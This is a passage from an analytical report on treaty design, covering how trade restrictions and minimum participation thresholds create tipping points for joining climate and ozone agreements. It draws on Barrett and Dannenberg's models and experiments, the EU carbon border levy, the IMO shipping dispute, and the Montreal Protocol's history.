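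The European threat had advantages that a climate club would lack. The United States had broken rules it had agreed to follow, a WTO panel had confirmed this, and the rules allowed the EU to respond. A state that declines to join a climate treaty has broken no such promise. Barrett asks who would have the right to decide what that state owes or how severely to punish it. If many governments thought the treaty unfair, sanctions might start a trade war instead of persuading them to join.

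Existing trade law only partly supports such trade measures. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position on them as ambiguous, though its rulings suggest it would look more favourably on a multilateral effort than on one country acting alone. Nordhaus acknowledges that his tariff would conflict with current rules, partly because it applies to all of a country's goods, however cleanly they were made.

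Even full participation would not be enough if states could avoid the tariffs by joining and then failing to contribute. Barrett therefore argues that trade restrictions must apply to parties that break the treaty as well as to non-parties. He adds that negotiators who expect real penalties may write weaker obligations so that nobody incurs them. Weaker obligations reduce the gain from free riding, which lowers the tipping point, but they also reduce what the treaty achieves.

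### Unequal states

When states differ, a government also has to consider which of its trading partners have joined. A state gains by joining if its trade with members is worth more than its trade with outsiders plus what it saves by free riding. With the same payoffs, where free trade with all its partners is worth 12 and free riding saves it 3, members must account for more than 62.5 per cent of the value of its trade.

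A state that depends on a single market for 70 per cent of that value would join the treaty if that market did, even if no one else joined. A state that trades mainly with non-members might stay out even after most of the world had joined. There may therefore be no single number of members beyond which every state wants to join, and how far participation spreads could depend on the order in which states ratify.

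Barrett and Dannenberg name this as a limit of their model, along with the lack of a detailed account of trade. A fuller account would include leakage, the movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties. For example, if a treaty makes steel more expensive to produce in member countries, steelmakers elsewhere may expand and emit more. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to make a small group of countries less willing to act without a trade measure, but more willing to adopt one.

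### Border charges and the EU levy

A trade measure can deal with leakage without trying to force any state to join. Barrett describes a border adjustment under which importers pay the domestic carbon price on the emissions from making a product, and exporters get a rebate. Foreign producers then gain no advantage from weaker climate rules in their own countries.

The charge is hard to calculate, since two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions, depending on how their factories get electricity. It also doesn't penalize most free riding, because it applies only to exports. Nordhaus's example is coal-fired power in the United States, which exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so the charge would have almost no effect on one of the country's main sources of emissions. A tariff on all goods doesn't vary with the carbon emitted in making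 them, but it threatens far more of an outsider's trade.

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is an emissions charge of this sort. Importers owe the charge on goods brought in from January 2026 onward, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers. They must buy certificates at a price linked to the EU's own carbon market, but can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The first certificates, for 2026 imports, go on sale in February 2027.

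That deduction gives other governments some reason to price carbon, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the levy doesn't depend on whether a country has joined a climate treaty, and the cost to an exporter doesn't rise as other countries join one. The levy alone therefore doesn't create a tipping point. Similar levies in many large markets might create one, if the exports they covered were worth enough to outweigh the gain from free riding.

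### American pressure on the shipping framework

States can also use trade threats to keep others out of an agreement. A recent case concerns the proposed Net-Zero Framework of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, to charge large ships whose fuel does not meet emissions standards. Some of the money would reward ships that use the cleanest fuels.

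In April 2025, American diplomats left the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that supported the plan. Sixty-three delegations approved it anyway (Zaritsky and Patrick 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). The United States objected to a fee that an international body would collect and spend. It also exports more liquefied natural gas than any other country, and the chair of its maritime commission wanted the rules to favour that fuel.

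The threats had become more specific by October 2025, when states met to adopt the framework. The American secretaries of state and transportation warned that its supporters could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on ships' crews. They also threatened to sanction individual officials, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework*. On 17 October, the states voted narrowly to postpone the decision for a year.

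The five-state example shows how one outsider could have this effect. Let b be 3, and suppose that one state will never join and penalizes those that do, on top of the usual tariffs. If three of the other four have joined, the fourth gets 17 by joining and 14 by staying out, before the extra penalty. A penalty of more than 3 is therefore enough to keep it out. Joining is even less attractive when there are fewer members, so such a penalty removes the tipping point.

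Such a penalty also undermines the argument that signing can't hurt, because a minimum participation clause does not protect governments from a powerful state that punishes them for signing or voting for the text.

It is less clear how many votes the American threats changed. Other opponents, including Liberia and the major oil producers Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, had their own reasons. Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to abstain or vote against the rest of the EU, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). The critics doubted that the money would be well spent. The vaguer threat in April had not stopped the plan's approval, so the October vote could reflect the stronger threats, second thoughts about the costs, or both.

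The United States kept up the pressure in March 2026 by asking the IMO to stop considering the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). At a meeting that ended on 1 May, the other members instead kept the framework as the basis for negotiation but allowed rival proposals. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) describes two blocs of similar size, one defending the carbon charge and the other trying to reopen the deal.

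Researchers at University College London found that most of the states that spoke in a week of technical talks in late November still backed the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But the talks produced no agreed text, and the IMO's environment committee did not vote on adoption when it met the following week.

On 4 December, the last day of that meeting, members expected to continue negotiating in 2027. A proposal from the chair of the technical talks would reopen the fuel targets for 2028 to 2035 and initially merge the two emissions standards into one, according to Ship & Bunker's *Net-Zero Framework Faces Risk of Being Watered Down* (2026). The rules might then take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. Any substantive change must circulate for six months before adoption, the IMO's secretary-general said in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief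 warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026). Weaker targets might win back some reluctant governments by lowering the cost of compliance, but the United States objects to the charge itself, so lower targets would not remove its reason to punish supporters.

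## Expectations and laboratory tests

A treaty can fail even if every government knows it would benefit. In the coordination game that trade measures create, a government that expects the others to stay out should stay out too. If all five states in the example expect this, all five stay out. Their expectations prove correct, so they have no reason to expect anything different next time.

This can happen even when governments aren't pessimistic. When free trade with each partner is worth only 1, the tipping point is 87.5 per cent of the other states. So five governments that each thought the others were 80 per cent likely to join would all stay out, and would probably be less hopeful about the others joining afterwards.

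*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article on treaty ratification, presents minimum participation clauses as a way to deal with this uncertainty about whether other states are willing to cooperate. Such a clause removes the danger of signing early, but a government that expects the treaty to fail still has no particular reason to sign.

Somebody must also propose a treaty with trade measures, and enough governments must prefer it to one without them. The treaty without them is attractive because a state can free ride without risking its trade. A free rider then gets 25 when the other four contribute, whereas no state can get more than 22 from the treaty with trade measures.

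### The trade-linkage experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people choose the linked treaty, and whether it then works, with 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, all players simultaneously handed in either a red card to contribute or a black card to keep the money, and then saw what the others had done. The payoffs matched the five-state example, with trade worth 3 per partner in half of the groups and 1 in the other half. The instructions didn't mention trade or public goods. A player who averaged 20 tokens a round took home €20.

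For the first five rounds, players received their gains from trade whichever card they handed in. The group then voted on whether to link trade to contributions for the next five rounds, and voted again after every five rounds, four times in all. Everyone could see how the others had voted.

In some groups, a single vote for the link put all five players into the linked game. Every player, including anyone who had voted for the link, could still choose whether to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg use this rule to represent states that link the issues on their own, without a treaty.

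Other groups played under a threshold rule, which works like a minimum participation clause set at the tipping point. The link needed three votes to take effect when trade was worth 3, and four when trade was worth 1. If it took effect, those who had voted for it had to contribute in all five rounds, while the rest could choose whether to. At the next vote, anyone could leave by voting against the link.

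There were 20 groups for each combination of rule and trade value:

| | Groups that linked, first vote | Contributions in those groups | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3, one-vote rule | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Trade worth 3, threshold of three | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Trade worth 1, one-vote rule | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
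| Trade worth 1, threshold of four | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The difference between the rules is clearest when trade is worth 1 and the tipping point is therefore high. Under the one-vote rule, every group tried the link immediately, but players contributed only 58 per cent of the time. They averaged 10.8 tokens a round, slightly less than the 11.3 they had earned without the link. Under the threshold rule, only eight of the 20 groups linked at the first vote, but everyone in those groups contributed and earned 14 tokens, the most that all five players could earn at the same time. Fifteen groups had linked by the last vote, and the average contribution rate in linked groups never fell below 97 per cent.

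Those near-perfect contributions are less impressive than they look. The software made at least four of the five players contribute, which guaranteed 80 per cent, and any remaining player got 14 by contributing and 13 by refusing. The number of groups that voted for the link is more informative, because nothing forced players to see its advantage, and at first most groups had fewer than four who did.

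When trade was worth 3, the one-vote rule did much better. Nineteen of the 20 groups tried the link at some point, and 15 of them coordinated well. Average earnings over all groups, linked or not, did not differ significantly between the two rules. The threshold groups coordinated more reliably but took longer to link, and until then they cooperated poorly. When trade was worth 1, the threshold groups earned significantly more, about 13 tokens a round in the last five rounds, compared with just under 12 for the one-vote groups. At both trade values, the worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the threshold rule.

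So there is a trade-off between trying early and coordinating reliably. Groups that hadn't linked early under the threshold rule often did so later. But in 15 of the 18 cases where a group linked under the one-vote rule and failed to coordinate, it either kept linking and failing or gave up on the link. This fits the idea that expectations confirm themselves, since players who have seen one attempt fail have good reason to expect the next to fail too.

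### Why players voted against a treaty they couldn't lose from

In theory, voting for the link under the threshold rule could only help. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that many players expected the others to behave the same way with or without it. When trade is worth 3, a player who thinks half of the others will contribute in either game expects a payoff of 21 from free riding without the link, and less from contributing with it. Such a player overlooks that the link gives the others a reason to contribute.

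Their questionnaire fits this explanation. Under the threshold rule, players who had never been in the linked game expected much the same behaviour in both games, while players who had been in it expected behaviour to differ. But they answered after playing, so their experience may have shaped their beliefs rather than the reverse. The first vote is better evidence, since nobody had yet tried the link. Players under the threshold rule were more likely to vote for it if the rest of their group had contributed little in the opening round. People seem to have turned to the link when they doubted that voluntary cooperation would last.

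### Voting without commitment

Unlike the one-vote rule, the threshold rule requires several votes and binds the people who cast them. To separate these effects, Barrett and Dannenberg ran a third treatment that required the same three or four votes but didn't oblige anyone to contribute afterwards. They compare this treatment to a decision by the conference that oversees the United Nations climate convention. Such a decision can pass with a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but it doesn't legally bind the states that voted for it.

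This non-binding vote didn't raise earnings above those under the one-vote rule in any part of the experiment. When trade was worth 1, only a quarter of groups linked at the first vote and 40 per cent at the last. When voters were bound, 75 per cent linked at the last vote. Contributions in linked groups were 84 to 90 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a multilateral agreement is valuable because it assures each party of what the others will do, not because it lets governments state their intentions.

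The statistical support for this is moderate. Groups with binding votes earned significantly more than groups with non-binding votes after one of the four votes when trade was worth 3, and after two of the four when it was worth 1. None of the three treatments tested a rule under which one vote is enough to link but the voter must contribute. Commitment alone would probably not work, because a lone voter would get 2 if nobody followed. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires a majority both to agree and to commit.

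### Choosing a game with a lower maximum

In the trade-linkage experiment, a fully successful linked treaty paid as much as full voluntary cooperation. But rules that change incentives can be less efficient. MARPOL, for example, requires tankers to have equipment that keeps their oil separate from their ballast water. This equipment was expensive and reduced how much cargo a ship could carry. In theory, limiting oil discharges directly would have been cheaper, but governments found discharges much harder to monitor than equipment.

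*Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) reports an earlier experiment on this kind of choice, with 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of five. Before each of four blocks of five rounds, each group chose between two games by simple majority vote. Everyone saw the votes, and nobody was bound to contribute.

One game was the prisoners' dilemma from the start of this report, in which a player gets 10 if all five contribute and 13 by free riding on the other four. The alternative was a tipping game, in which a player who doesn't contribute gets 5 whatever the others do. There were two versions of it, and each group was offered only one:

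| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing, cheap version | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff from contributing, costly version | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Payoff from not contributing, either version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the cheap version, a player gains by contributing once two others do, and the best result is as good as full cooperation in the dilemma. The costly version takes 2 from everyone who contributes. In that version, a player gains by contributing once three others do, and full participation yields 8 instead of 10, which is still better than the 5 that everyone gets in the dilemma if nobody contributes.

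Of the 20 groups offered the cheap version, 11 chose it at the first vote and the other nine switched to it at the second. None switched back, and the groups almost always contributed.

All 20 groups offered the costly version started with the dilemma. Only 11 per cent of players voted for the tipping game at first, rising to 51 per cent at the last vote, and ten groups never tried it:

| Block of five rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
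|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose the tipping game | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Contributions in the dilemma | 39% | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| Contributions in the tipping game | – | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Average payoff in the dilemma | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Average payoff in the tipping game | – | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Groups lost little by starting with the dilemma. They earned an average of 7.0 in the first block, nearly as much as the tipping game paid later, because many people contributed at first even though free riding paid more. Staying with the dilemma did more harm, because the share of players who contributed fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth.

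The groups that switched might have contained more cooperative or more perceptive people, so other groups might not have gained by following them. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore looked at players who voted for the dilemma but were outvoted. In the last block, these players earned an average of 7.3, while those who voted for the dilemma and got it earned 5.6. Three-quarters of the players who kept voting for the dilemma after their group switched away from it earned more than they had before. These comparisons can't rule out differences between groups, but they make it likely that most groups still in the dilemma would have done better by leaving.

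### Why groups stayed with the dilemma

A group switched only if it was disappointed with the dilemma and also expected the tipping game to go better. Groups that cooperated relatively well in the dilemma were less disappointed, so they were more likely to choose it again even though it paid less.

The second condition depended on what players expected of one another. In groups that had tried the costly tipping game, 84 per cent of players said they had very much expected the others to contribute in it, and 26 per cent said the same of the dilemma. In groups that had never tried the tipping game, the figures were 38 per cent for the tipping game and 30 per cent for the dilemma. Players in these groups apparently thought that cooperation depended more on the people in the group than on the rules. When asked to advise future players, 82 per cent of them recommended the dilemma, and one typical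 answer was to "wish them a more cooperative group than the one I had".

In another treatment, 20 groups had to play one block of the dilemma and one block of the costly tipping game before they voted. Fifteen of them chose the tipping game in at least one of the next two votes. Only two of the 20 groups without this experience had chosen it in their first two votes.

The other five groups had failed to coordinate during their compulsory turn at the tipping game, and none of them chose it again. They weren't optimistic about the dilemma either, since they contributed only 8 per cent of the time when they returned to it, but they had stopped expecting the tipping game to work. A trial can therefore persuade a group to adopt a better rule or discourage it from ever doing so, depending on how the trial goes.

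These five failures probably happened because nobody had voted first. A player who votes for the tipping game presumably intends to contribute, so three public votes should reassure the others that it will succeed. Every group that voted for the costly version coordinated, even though the votes were not binding. In the trade-linkage experiment, a non-binding vote also produced contributions of 97 to 99 per cent when trade was worth 3. It was less reliable when trade was worth 1 and the fifth player gained by contributing only if the other four did. Commitment may therefore matter most when the tipping point is high, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

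MARPOL's history resembles that of the groups that switched late. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, governments tried for more than 50 years to limit discharges directly before they adopted the equipment standard in the 1970s. They had presumably been disappointed with the first approach for some time, but like the students, they also needed reason to think the second would work.

### Students and governments

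The students were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, whereas diplomats may negotiate for years. Talking should make coordination easier, because a government that will join only if others do has good reason to tell them so. Governments can also ask economists to work out how a trade measure would change everyone's incentives, so they may be less likely than students to assume that behaviour would be the same under either rule.

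In other respects the students had an easier task than negotiators would. They all had identical positions in the game and knew every payoff exactly, and Barrett and Dannenberg had already set the threshold at the tipping point. Negotiators would have to estimate the tipping point from uncertain figures on trade and compliance costs. In the experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, players chose the threshold themselves, but the game had no tipping point.

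The software also enforced every commitment, whereas a real party can break a treaty or drop its tariffs on outsiders if they become too expensive. The trade-linkage experiment therefore shows what a binding threshold can achieve when members keep their commitments, but doesn't test whether they would. Trade also stayed intact whenever a group decided against the link. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a failed attempt at linkage among real states could lead to a trade war, which they did not model.

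Research on the people who make these decisions provides a partial check. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to international climate negotiations. A survey can record what delegates favour, but not what they would do when the result depends on one another's choices. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, ran an experiment with elites, but it was more about whether parties keep their promises than whether enough of them join.

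The comparisons between rules are therefore more likely than the percentages to apply to governments. There is no reason to expect 40 per cent of treaty conferences to adopt a linked treaty at the first attempt. It is more plausible that a rule that protects early signatories will gain support slowly, and that a failed attempt without such protection will discourage governments from trying again.

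A slow start could do more harm in a real treaty than in these experiments, though. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) describe groups with fixed membership that play a limited number of rounds. The trade-linkage groups were similar, and a group that lacked the votes for a link could vote again five rounds later. Governments may need years to reopen negotiations, and the harm the treaty was meant to prevent can continue in the meantime.

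## The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combines a threshold with a loss of trade for countries that stay out, the two devices that students in the trade-linkage experiment could vote for. Negotiators adopted it on 16 September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and halons, used to put out fires. These chemicals destroy the ozone that shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The protocol is subsidiary to the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), which is a different treaty from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

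Membership became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Barrett argues that the protocol shows the right rules can make states want to join and comply. But ozone depletion was an unusually favourable problem for cooperation, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the rules.

### Eleven ratifications and two-thirds of consumption

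The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* reproduces the protocol's conditions for entry into force. The protocol needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. It could not enter into force before 1 January 1989, or before its parent convention had met its own entry condition.

The treaty needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of global consumption. Eleven states that used few CFCs therefore could not bring it into force by themselves, and neither could a handful of the largest consumers. Any group of states with more than a third of consumption could block it.

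The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists when governments ratified. Forty-five states and the European Economic Community signed. Mexico ratified first, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. The number of ratifications passed eleven on 17 October. By the end of the year 29 states and the Community had ratified, and the protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest possible date.

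Fourteen of those 30 ratifications came in the last 16 days of December, eight of them on 16 December from seven Community members and the Community itself. Article 2 explains much of this cluster more simply than a rush to be in from the start. It allowed members of a regional bloc to meet their consumption limits jointly, provided that every member and the bloc itself were parties. This was in effect a second minimum participation clause for one group of states, with a threshold of 100 per cent. All twelve Community members had ratified by the new year.

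In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the two-thirds threshold would match the tipping point if free riding were worth a third as much as the trade at stake. The treaty contains no such calculation, and consumption is only a rough guide to trade. A country that made all its own CFCs counted heavily toward the threshold, although it may have bought or sold few abroad. Consumption did have the practical advantage that negotiators could estimate it from 1986 data.

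### What the trade clauses cover

The restrictions on trade with non-parties took effect in stages, alongside the limits on the chemicals themselves:

| Date | Requirement in the 1987 text |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | Freeze on CFC consumption at the 1986 level |
| By January 1990 | Ban on importing CFCs and halons from non-parties |
| By January 1992 | List of products containing the chemicals, with an import ban within a year of the list taking effect |
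| January 1993 | Exports to non-parties count as the exporter's own consumption |
| July 1993 | CFC limit falls to 80% of the 1986 level |
| By January 1994 | Decision on whether restrictions on goods merely made with the chemicals are feasible |
| July 1998 | CFC limit falls to 50% of the 1986 level |

Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties and stop offering new subsidies, loans or guarantees for them.

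The limits apply to production and consumption separately. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 10 and exports 30 therefore consumes 80 tonnes. If it closes a factory and buys the same amount abroad, its production falls but its consumption doesn't. A limit on production alone would have let a country meet its target by moving factories elsewhere.

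The rule for 1993 discouraged exports to non-parties without banning them. If the country in the example sells its 30 tonnes to other parties, its consumption is still 80 tonnes. If it sells them to non-parties, its consumption is 110 tonnes, so it has to use 30 tonnes less at home to stay within its limit. This became harder as the limits fell. The 1987 text banned such exports only for developing-country parties, but the amended text (available from the Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025) extends the ban to all parties.

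The definition of consumption excludes chemicals already inside a manufactured product, so a party that imported a refrigerator containing CFCs added nothing to its consumption. Without the ban on products, manufacturers in non-party states could have kept using CFCs to supply customers in party states. The parties later adopted a list of the products covered, which includes refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and portable fire extinguishers.

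Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, were harder to restrict. Barrett reports that experts decided a ban on these goods was impracticable, and the parties never adopted one. Customs officers can find CFCs inside a refrigerator, but they can't tell by looking at a circuit board which solvent the factory used.

A state could also avoid the bans without joining. Under Article 4, parties may keep importing from a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the state complies fully with the treaty's limits and trade rules and has submitted data to prove it. The penalty therefore falls on states that fail to control the chemicals, rather than on every state that stays out. This exception partly answers Barrett's question about who has the right to punish a state that made no promise.

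Article 8 of the 1987 text left the parties to decide at their first meeting how to treat those that did not comply. The trade measures in Article 4 applied only to non-parties, although Rabe (2026) describes the protocol as having formal trade sanctions for national non-compliance.

States could not get easier terms by waiting to join. Under Article 17, a state that joined late immediately took on all the obligations that already applied to the original parties, so its factories would have had less time to adjust than if it had joined at the start. Developing countries had their own timetable.

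### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

A developing country could delay its cuts by ten years as long as it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. The original treaty also promised help in getting substitutes, but created no fund and committed no money. By late 1989 neither China nor India had signed or ratified.

In 1990 the parties agreed in London to an amendment that established the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund in shares set by the United Nations scale of assessments, and it covers the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

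The London Amendment had its own threshold of 20 ratifications and was due to take effect at the start of 1992. According to a United Nations handbook on the protocol, too few parties ratified in time, so it took effect on 10 August instead. An interim fund had begun work in 1991, so some of the money was not delayed.

In the five-state example, the fund lowers the tipping point for the states it pays. When free trade is worth 1 per partner, a state gains by joining only after more than 3.5 others have joined. If the fund repays 2 of the 5 that the state gives up by contributing, the tipping point falls to 2.5. If the fund repays all 5, the tipping point falls to 1, and the state would gain 2 by joining even without a trade measure. A fund that covers the whole cost could therefore explain why a developing country joined, with or without a trade ban. This calculation leaves out the cost to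 the states that pay into the fund.

The initial obligations were modest, a halving of CFC use over about ten years, which also kept the tipping point low. The parties tightened the obligations after more states had joined. Under Article 2, if consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can speed up the cuts in substances already covered, provided that those in favor represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. Unlike an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, such an adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. The adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 took effect for every party in September 1993.

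According to Barrett, the parties had adjusted and amended the treaty seven times by 1998. A government that ratified in 1988 had therefore accepted both a 50 per cent cut and a procedure that could turn that cut into a phase-out.

### Why the ban was credible

A small group that imposes general tariffs on outsiders may later prefer to drop them. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was different because it also prevented leakage. Once a party had cut its own use of CFCs, open trade would have let factories in non-member states make CFC products for its customers. Its own manufacturers would have lost sales, and the ozone layer would have gained less. A party therefore had reason to keep the ban even if it brought in no other states.

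This argument is strongest for the ban on imported products containing the controlled chemicals. The protocol's definition of consumption included imports of the chemicals themselves, so each imported tonne used up part of a party's allowance. It did not include chemicals contained in imported products, so preventing leakage into party states depended mostly on the product ban. The ban also hurt a country that exported refrigerators more than one that bought a few drums of coolant.

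Article 4 required each party to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties by January 1990, unless the meeting of parties had cleared the state concerned. Many states were still outside the protocol at that date, so Barrett's claim that parties never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough to change behaviour, can't be literally true of the whole period. It is more plausible that no significant state chose to stay out permanently and face the restrictions.

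Ratification dates give this some support. Another 20 states joined between January and early November 1989, raising the total from 30 to 50 in the months before the import ban was due. Singapore joined on 5 January, four days after entry into force. But governments had other reasons to act that year, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a single treaty's dates. A statistical model is a better way to test whether one ratification made others more likely.

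### Wagner's study of ratification dates

In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, Wagner (2016) built such a model and fitted it to the dates when states ratified the Montreal Protocol. He also applied the method to European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

In the model, each government decides in every period whether to join. The net benefit of membership rises over time, so states would eventually join even if they ignored one another, but other states' decisions affect when they join. Economists call ratifications strategic complements if each new member makes joining more attractive, which speeds up later ratifications, and strategic substitutes if each new member makes staying out more attractive, which slows them down.

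In the five-state prisoners' dilemma, a state's gain from staying out doesn't depend on what other states do. Evidence of complementarity, meaning that joining becomes more attractive as more states join, therefore favours the view that states were playing a coordination game.

*The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of statistical research on treaty ratification, reports that Wagner found strong complementarity in the Montreal Protocol, meaning that ratification by some states encouraged others to ratify. This effect brought ratification forward by an average of 208 days, or 12 per cent, which implies that a typical state took between four and five years to ratify.

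Wagner then examined possible reasons through counterfactual experiments, in which he used the model to predict when states would have ratified if one influence were absent. He considered trade and economic dependence, reputation and links to other issues, and fairness. Trade and economic dependence seems to have mattered most. Elsewhere in the survey, Bellelli and colleagues report that trade relationships reduced ratification time by 11 per cent. If the two percentages are comparable, trade accounts for nearly all of the effect.

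This estimate is the best quantitative support for Barrett's account, but it supports only a limited version. Barrett's model predicts that few states join before the tipping point and all of them join after it. A speed-up of 208 days is a weaker effect, and it is not evidence that states would have stayed out permanently without the ban. The estimate is also an average, so trade could have been decisive for a few states and hardly mattered for many others.

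Coordination within blocs also complicates any study of this kind. The eight ratifications on 16 December 1988 came from close trading partners that also belonged to one organisation and had planned to ratify together. Letting the benefits of membership rise over time can account for changes that affected every country, such as better evidence of ozone loss, but it may not account for pressures that affected only a group of neighbours.

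Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extend the approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Their model lets countries differ and withdraw, and they use it to estimate how much mechanisms that encourage complementarity can speed up full participation.

### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that most states would have controlled CFCs anyway. Ozone depletion harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and Barrett describes the cost of substitutes as modest. If a contribution in the five-state example still cost 5 but brought the contributor itself 6 instead of 2, each state would contribute regardless of what the others did, and the treaty would need neither a threshold nor a trade ban. One statistical study by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, included in Bellelli and colleagues'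 survey, found only weak incentives to free ride on the Montreal Protocol.

Barrett accepts that the initial conditions were "unusually favourable", but argues that the task looks easy only in hindsight. In 1987 nobody knew how cheap the substitutes would become. Patents on them rose sharply after the agreement, so the treaty probably helped create the low costs that now seem to explain its success. Large benefits also explain rich countries' participation better than that of poor countries. A government with little money for refrigeration, and more immediate health problems than skin cancer, had less reason to pay for substitutes.

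The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, surely made governments more willing to act, which can explain why they negotiated a treaty in 1987 and strengthened it soon afterwards. But because the news reached every government at about the same time, the discovery can't easily explain why a state tended to ratify sooner when its trading partners had done so.

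The effect of chemical companies' interests is harder to separate from that of the trade ban. Rabe emphasises deep divisions within the industry. Some firms, including major American ones, were already developing and patenting the next generation of chemicals, and saw an advantage in a treaty that would spread those chemicals around the world. The companies that made the old chemicals were also best placed to make the replacements, as Barrett notes, so the treaty opened new markets for them while it closed old ones.

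But these firms benefited from the treaty partly because of the trade restrictions, without which competitors in non-party states could have kept selling cheaper CFC products. The ban helped create industry support for the treaty, and that support made governments more willing to keep the ban, so a study of ratification dates can't separate their effects. Industry support also explains why producing countries backed the treaty better than it explains why countries without a chemical industry joined.

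Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows how much substitutes and industrial interests mattered. The parties later added it to the same treaty, with its trade rules and fund. But some farmers had no alternative they liked as well, and the United States obtained exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline for rich countries. This is evidence about how states behave after joining. A ban on trade with non-parties could not have stopped parties from granting one another exemptions.

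The Multilateral Fund is the main competing explanation for why developing countries joined. China and India stayed out while they faced a trade ban with no guaranteed money, and joined after the fund existed. This suggests that the threat of the ban was not enough to bring in the two largest developing countries. It does not show that money alone would have been enough, because the ban on imports of the chemicals was already in force by then and the ban on products containing them was due to follow.

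According to a comparison of environmental treaties by Bellelli and colleagues, states are more likely to ratify those that provide financial or technical assistance to developing countries. Neumayer's study of six treaties and 175 countries separately supports the use of trade measures. It found that a country's level of imports and exports was related to ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade: the Montreal Protocol, CITES, which covers endangered species, and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals. The relationship was not statistically significant for the other three, which include the Kyoto Protocol.

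Neither the ozone hole nor the benefits of protecting the ozone layer would produce that pattern. But the comparison covers only three treaties on each side, and two of the three with trade restrictions are mainly about trade. A country that exports many chemicals or wild animals has an obvious reason to join such a treaty whether or not it penalises outsiders.

*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that trade liberalisation was associated with faster ratification of the Montreal amendments. This too fits Barrett's account, because countries with more trade had more to lose from exclusion. But a government that opens its markets may be more inclined to join treaties in general.

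The evidence can therefore partly separate the effect of trade from influences that affected every country at once. But it can't separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the industrial interests the ban strengthened, or show what the ban would have achieved in developing countries without the Multilateral Fund.

### Two thresholds in the Kigali Amendment

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett wrote in 2008 that the Montreal Protocol could not regulate HFCs directly because they don't harm the ozone layer. In October 2016 the parties amended the protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, to allow it to regulate them.

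UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016) has separate entry conditions for the limits on HFCs and for the ban on trading them with non-parties:

| | Limits on HFCs | Ban on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed | 20 | 70 |
| Earliest date | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2033 |

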